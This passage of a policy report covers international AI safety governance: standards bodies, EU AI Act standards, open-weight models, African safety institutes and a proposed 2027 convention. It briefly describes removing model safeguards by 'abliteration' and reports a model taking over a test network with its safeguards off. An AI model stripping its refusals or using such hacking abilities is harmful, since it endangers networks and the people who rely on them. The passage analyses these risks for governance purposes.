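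The main international standards bodies are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). They are private organisations made up of national bodies, and they run a joint AI committee, SC 42. In August 2024 the committee had 39 participating members and 26 observers. It had published 31 standards and was developing another 35. Each participating member has one vote. A draft normally passes if two thirds of those voting support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

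Companies can ignore these standards unless a law or a contract refers to them. They also have to pay to read most of them, because ISO and the IEC are funded partly by sales. Fort sees a further weakness in the committee's membership, because national standards bodies often know little about advanced AI and so depend on outside experts, many of whom work for AI companies. Safety institutions could instead advise their national delegations and represent the public interest.

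To turn "hiring software should be fair" into something an inspector can check, a committee has to settle at least four things:

1. Terms: which groups count, and what counts as an error.
2. An action: for example, the provider must compare the shares of qualified men and qualified women whom the software rejects.
3. A method: which data to use and how many people to include. With 100 qualified women in the sample, the measured rejection rate could easily be 10 percentage points too high or too low. With 400, the margin is about five points.
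4. Evidence: a record that lets someone else repeat the calculation.

The committee can also set a pass mark, but its members usually fail to agree on one. An ISO and IEC technical report from 2021 describes several competing measures of fairness without choosing between them. Their best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001 from 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. An auditor who certifies a company under it checks whether the company has a proper process for finding and reducing risks, so the company can pass and still sell a tool that rejects too many women.

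European standards for the AI Act have to be more specific because they carry legal weight. The Commission requests a standard from CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies responsible. Experts from national bodies draft it, and those bodies comment and vote. The Commission then assesses the result. Systems that follow the standard are presumed to comply with the Act's corresponding requirements only once the Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. One planned standard covers bias, and another covers transparency, human oversight and record-keeping. These standards were still in development in October 2026, and companies will need time to redesign their products before the rules apply.

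### Whether evaluators should set ethical standards

*Promoting responsible AI standards* (Ebers and Rizvi, 2025) argues that the network is the right forum for voluntary standards that are "both technical and ethical". The network could bring together experts on what values such as fairness require with experts on what tests can measure. If the network succeeded, a company could test its product once for several markets.

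The main objection is that evaluators have no mandate to make value judgements. A specialist in hacking can estimate how often a model will break into a network, but has no authority to decide how often is acceptable. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee takes this view of risk in general, holding that such decisions belong to a government accountable to Parliament. Agreement would also be difficult in practice, because the EU requires providers to look for and reduce bias, while an American executive order treats some corrections for bias as a distortion. The institutions answer to these governments, so a meeting of their technical staff is unlikely to settle the disagreement.

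Even so, evaluators cannot keep values out of their work entirely. The network's guide gives the example of a hiring tool that could aim either to miss as few strong candidates as possible or to pass as few weak ones as possible. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 100 are strong. One setting passes 90 of the strong candidates and 200 weak ones. A stricter setting passes 50 strong candidates and 20 weak ones. The first setting gives strong candidates a better chance but requires the employer to hold 220 more interviews. NAAIMES treats this choice as a matter of the client's objectives, though an applicant might well object.

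Ebers and Rizvi's proposal would work better if the two tasks were separated. The institutions could agree on how to measure and report a difference between men and women, and each legislature could decide how large a difference to allow. A standard method for testing models with paired CVs would not commit any government to a particular idea of fairness, but it would make the results public and comparable, which some governments might resist.

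### Models from abroad

National checks are least certain to work on foreign companies' models. Most leading developers are in the United States or China, and another country's government has no legal authority over them until they sell something in that country. A country with a large market can demand access to a model as a condition of sale, as the EU does. Smaller countries have to rely on the developer's goodwill or on the results of a larger partner's checks.

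A country that depends on foreign models can also lose access to them entirely. On 12 June 2026, after an American export-control decision, Anthropic switched off its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. In answers to the Dutch parliament, the state secretary for economic affairs, Aerdts (2026), confirmed that Dutch and other European users had abruptly lost access because of a purely domestic American decision, in which Europe had no say and no right of appeal. Governments that rely on foreign models have to weigh the risk of a dangerous model against the risk that their hospitals or ministries will come to depend on one that another government can turn off.

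Any institution can download and test an open-weight model without asking permission, as the British and American institutions did with Kimi K3, but by then everyone else can download it too. Users can also remove the model's safeguards, for instance by "abliteration", which means editing the trained parameters so that the model stops refusing requests. The signatories in Paris acknowledged this risk but did not agree on what to do about it.

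The most capable open-weight models are Chinese. Raschka calculated on 3 December, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), that the best one, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, by about six. For hacking, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) put the gap at six to seven months in October.

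That gap is roughly the time governments have to prepare. GPT-6 Astra, which took over AISI's hardest test network with its safeguards off, came out in September 2026. If the gap stays the same, anyone will be able to download a model with similar abilities by March or April 2027. The estimate is rough because developers of open-weight models may remove hacking material from their training data or withhold their strongest models. But a government that finds a dangerous ability in a closed model can use that time to warn hospitals, banks and software companies and help them fix the weaknesses the model exploited.

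Cooperation is especially valuable for open models, because an institution that tests a closed model early can warn every other country about what open models will later be able to do. Preventing a dangerous release is harder. Only China's government has a legal right to examine Chinese chatbots before launch, and its compulsory assessment barely covers hacking or weapons. If China agreed to test for these dangers and share the results with other governments, that would do more to prevent such a release than checks elsewhere, but those governments would need a way to confirm the results.

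### Countries with no institution

Kenya has belonged to the network from the start, but *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams et al., 2025) found no dedicated AI safety institute in Africa. Only 26.8% of the African states for which it had data showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. The paper proposes a five-point plan: an African AI Safety Institute, a policy centred on the human rights of the most vulnerable people, public education about AI, an early-warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages, and an annual African Union forum.

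One argument for a separate institute is that foreign testers are likely to overlook some risks. During Kenya's 2022 election, altered audio clips and automated accounts spread false stories that worsened ethnic tensions. A team in London could test whether a model will write propaganda, but might not recognise which rumours are dangerous in Kenya. There is also a language gap, since Kiswahili was the only African language among the ten in the network's multilingual exercise.

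Segun and colleagues also define safety more broadly than the British and American institutions do, to include social, economic and environmental harm. An institute that used this definition would be closer to the principles of 2019 and 2021, but it would need a wider range of staff and might do less on each subject. If the African Union's 55 members shared the cost of an institute with the budget Canada planned for its own, C$10 million a year, each would pay about C$180,000 a year, though specialists and computing power would be harder to find than the money.

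Independence could be the most difficult thing to secure for an institute that answered to the African Union's member governments, because it would have to be free to criticise how they use AI. In Uganda, for example, activists fear that the police will use facial recognition against the government's opponents, while the police say it has helped them arrest more than 836 suspects.

Countries could borrow expertise instead of building their own institutes. Britain's prime minister has offered other countries the help of the AI Security Institute, according to the Prime Minister's Office. This would be quicker, and probably better for testing whether AI models help people make weapons, since that danger is much the same everywhere. But Britain would still decide how much help to give, and its institute's remit does not include bias. A small local team could decide what to test and leave the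 most expensive tests to partners.

### The United Nations and the 2027 convention

Countries without a national AI safety institution can take part in international discussions of AI through the United Nations. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and, like the UN's climate panel, summarise research for governments without recommending policies. The assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The Dialogue is a meeting open to every member state, planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body can test a model or bind a government. The panel could still make the national institutions' results more useful by explaining where they agree, if the institutions publish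 enough of their work.

Britain hopes to get further through the G20, whose presidency it holds in 2027. The government wants international agreement before it introduces an AI law of its own, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Barker (2026) explains in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, has proposed a "Manchester Compact", named after the city that will host the G20 summit in November 2027. AISI is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami.

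Two of the compact's four proposed guardrails resemble the shared principles of human oversight and transparency. One is that people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, and the other is that developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. The remaining two cover independent checks on developers and public confidence that AI is a force for good, and none of the four mentions fairness.

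The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee is considering a more ambitious step, a global convention on AI safety and security that, unlike the compact, could be legally binding. Its long-term inquiry opened in October 2026 with evidence from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, followed by four leading developers and then AISI, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). In November it asked for evidence on how Britain could secure such a convention in 2027.

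The United States and China both belong to the G20, which gives it a great advantage over the meetings in Paris and the September appeal. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs both countries on board. A short political text by November 2027 is realistic, since the G20 took up the OECD principles within weeks of their adoption in 2019. It is unrealistic to expect a convention to be in force by then, because the Council of Europe's treaty had only one ratification 22 months after it opened for signature.

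A new convention would also need a way to detect cheating. This is harder for AI than for uranium, which inspectors can measure and seal in a storeroom, because a developer can copy a model to another computer without leaving physical evidence. Governments could start with duties that are easier to verify, such as reporting serious incidents and letting another country's institution repeat a sample of tests. Even then, the American and Chinese governments would have to let foreign experts examine models they regard as strategic assets.
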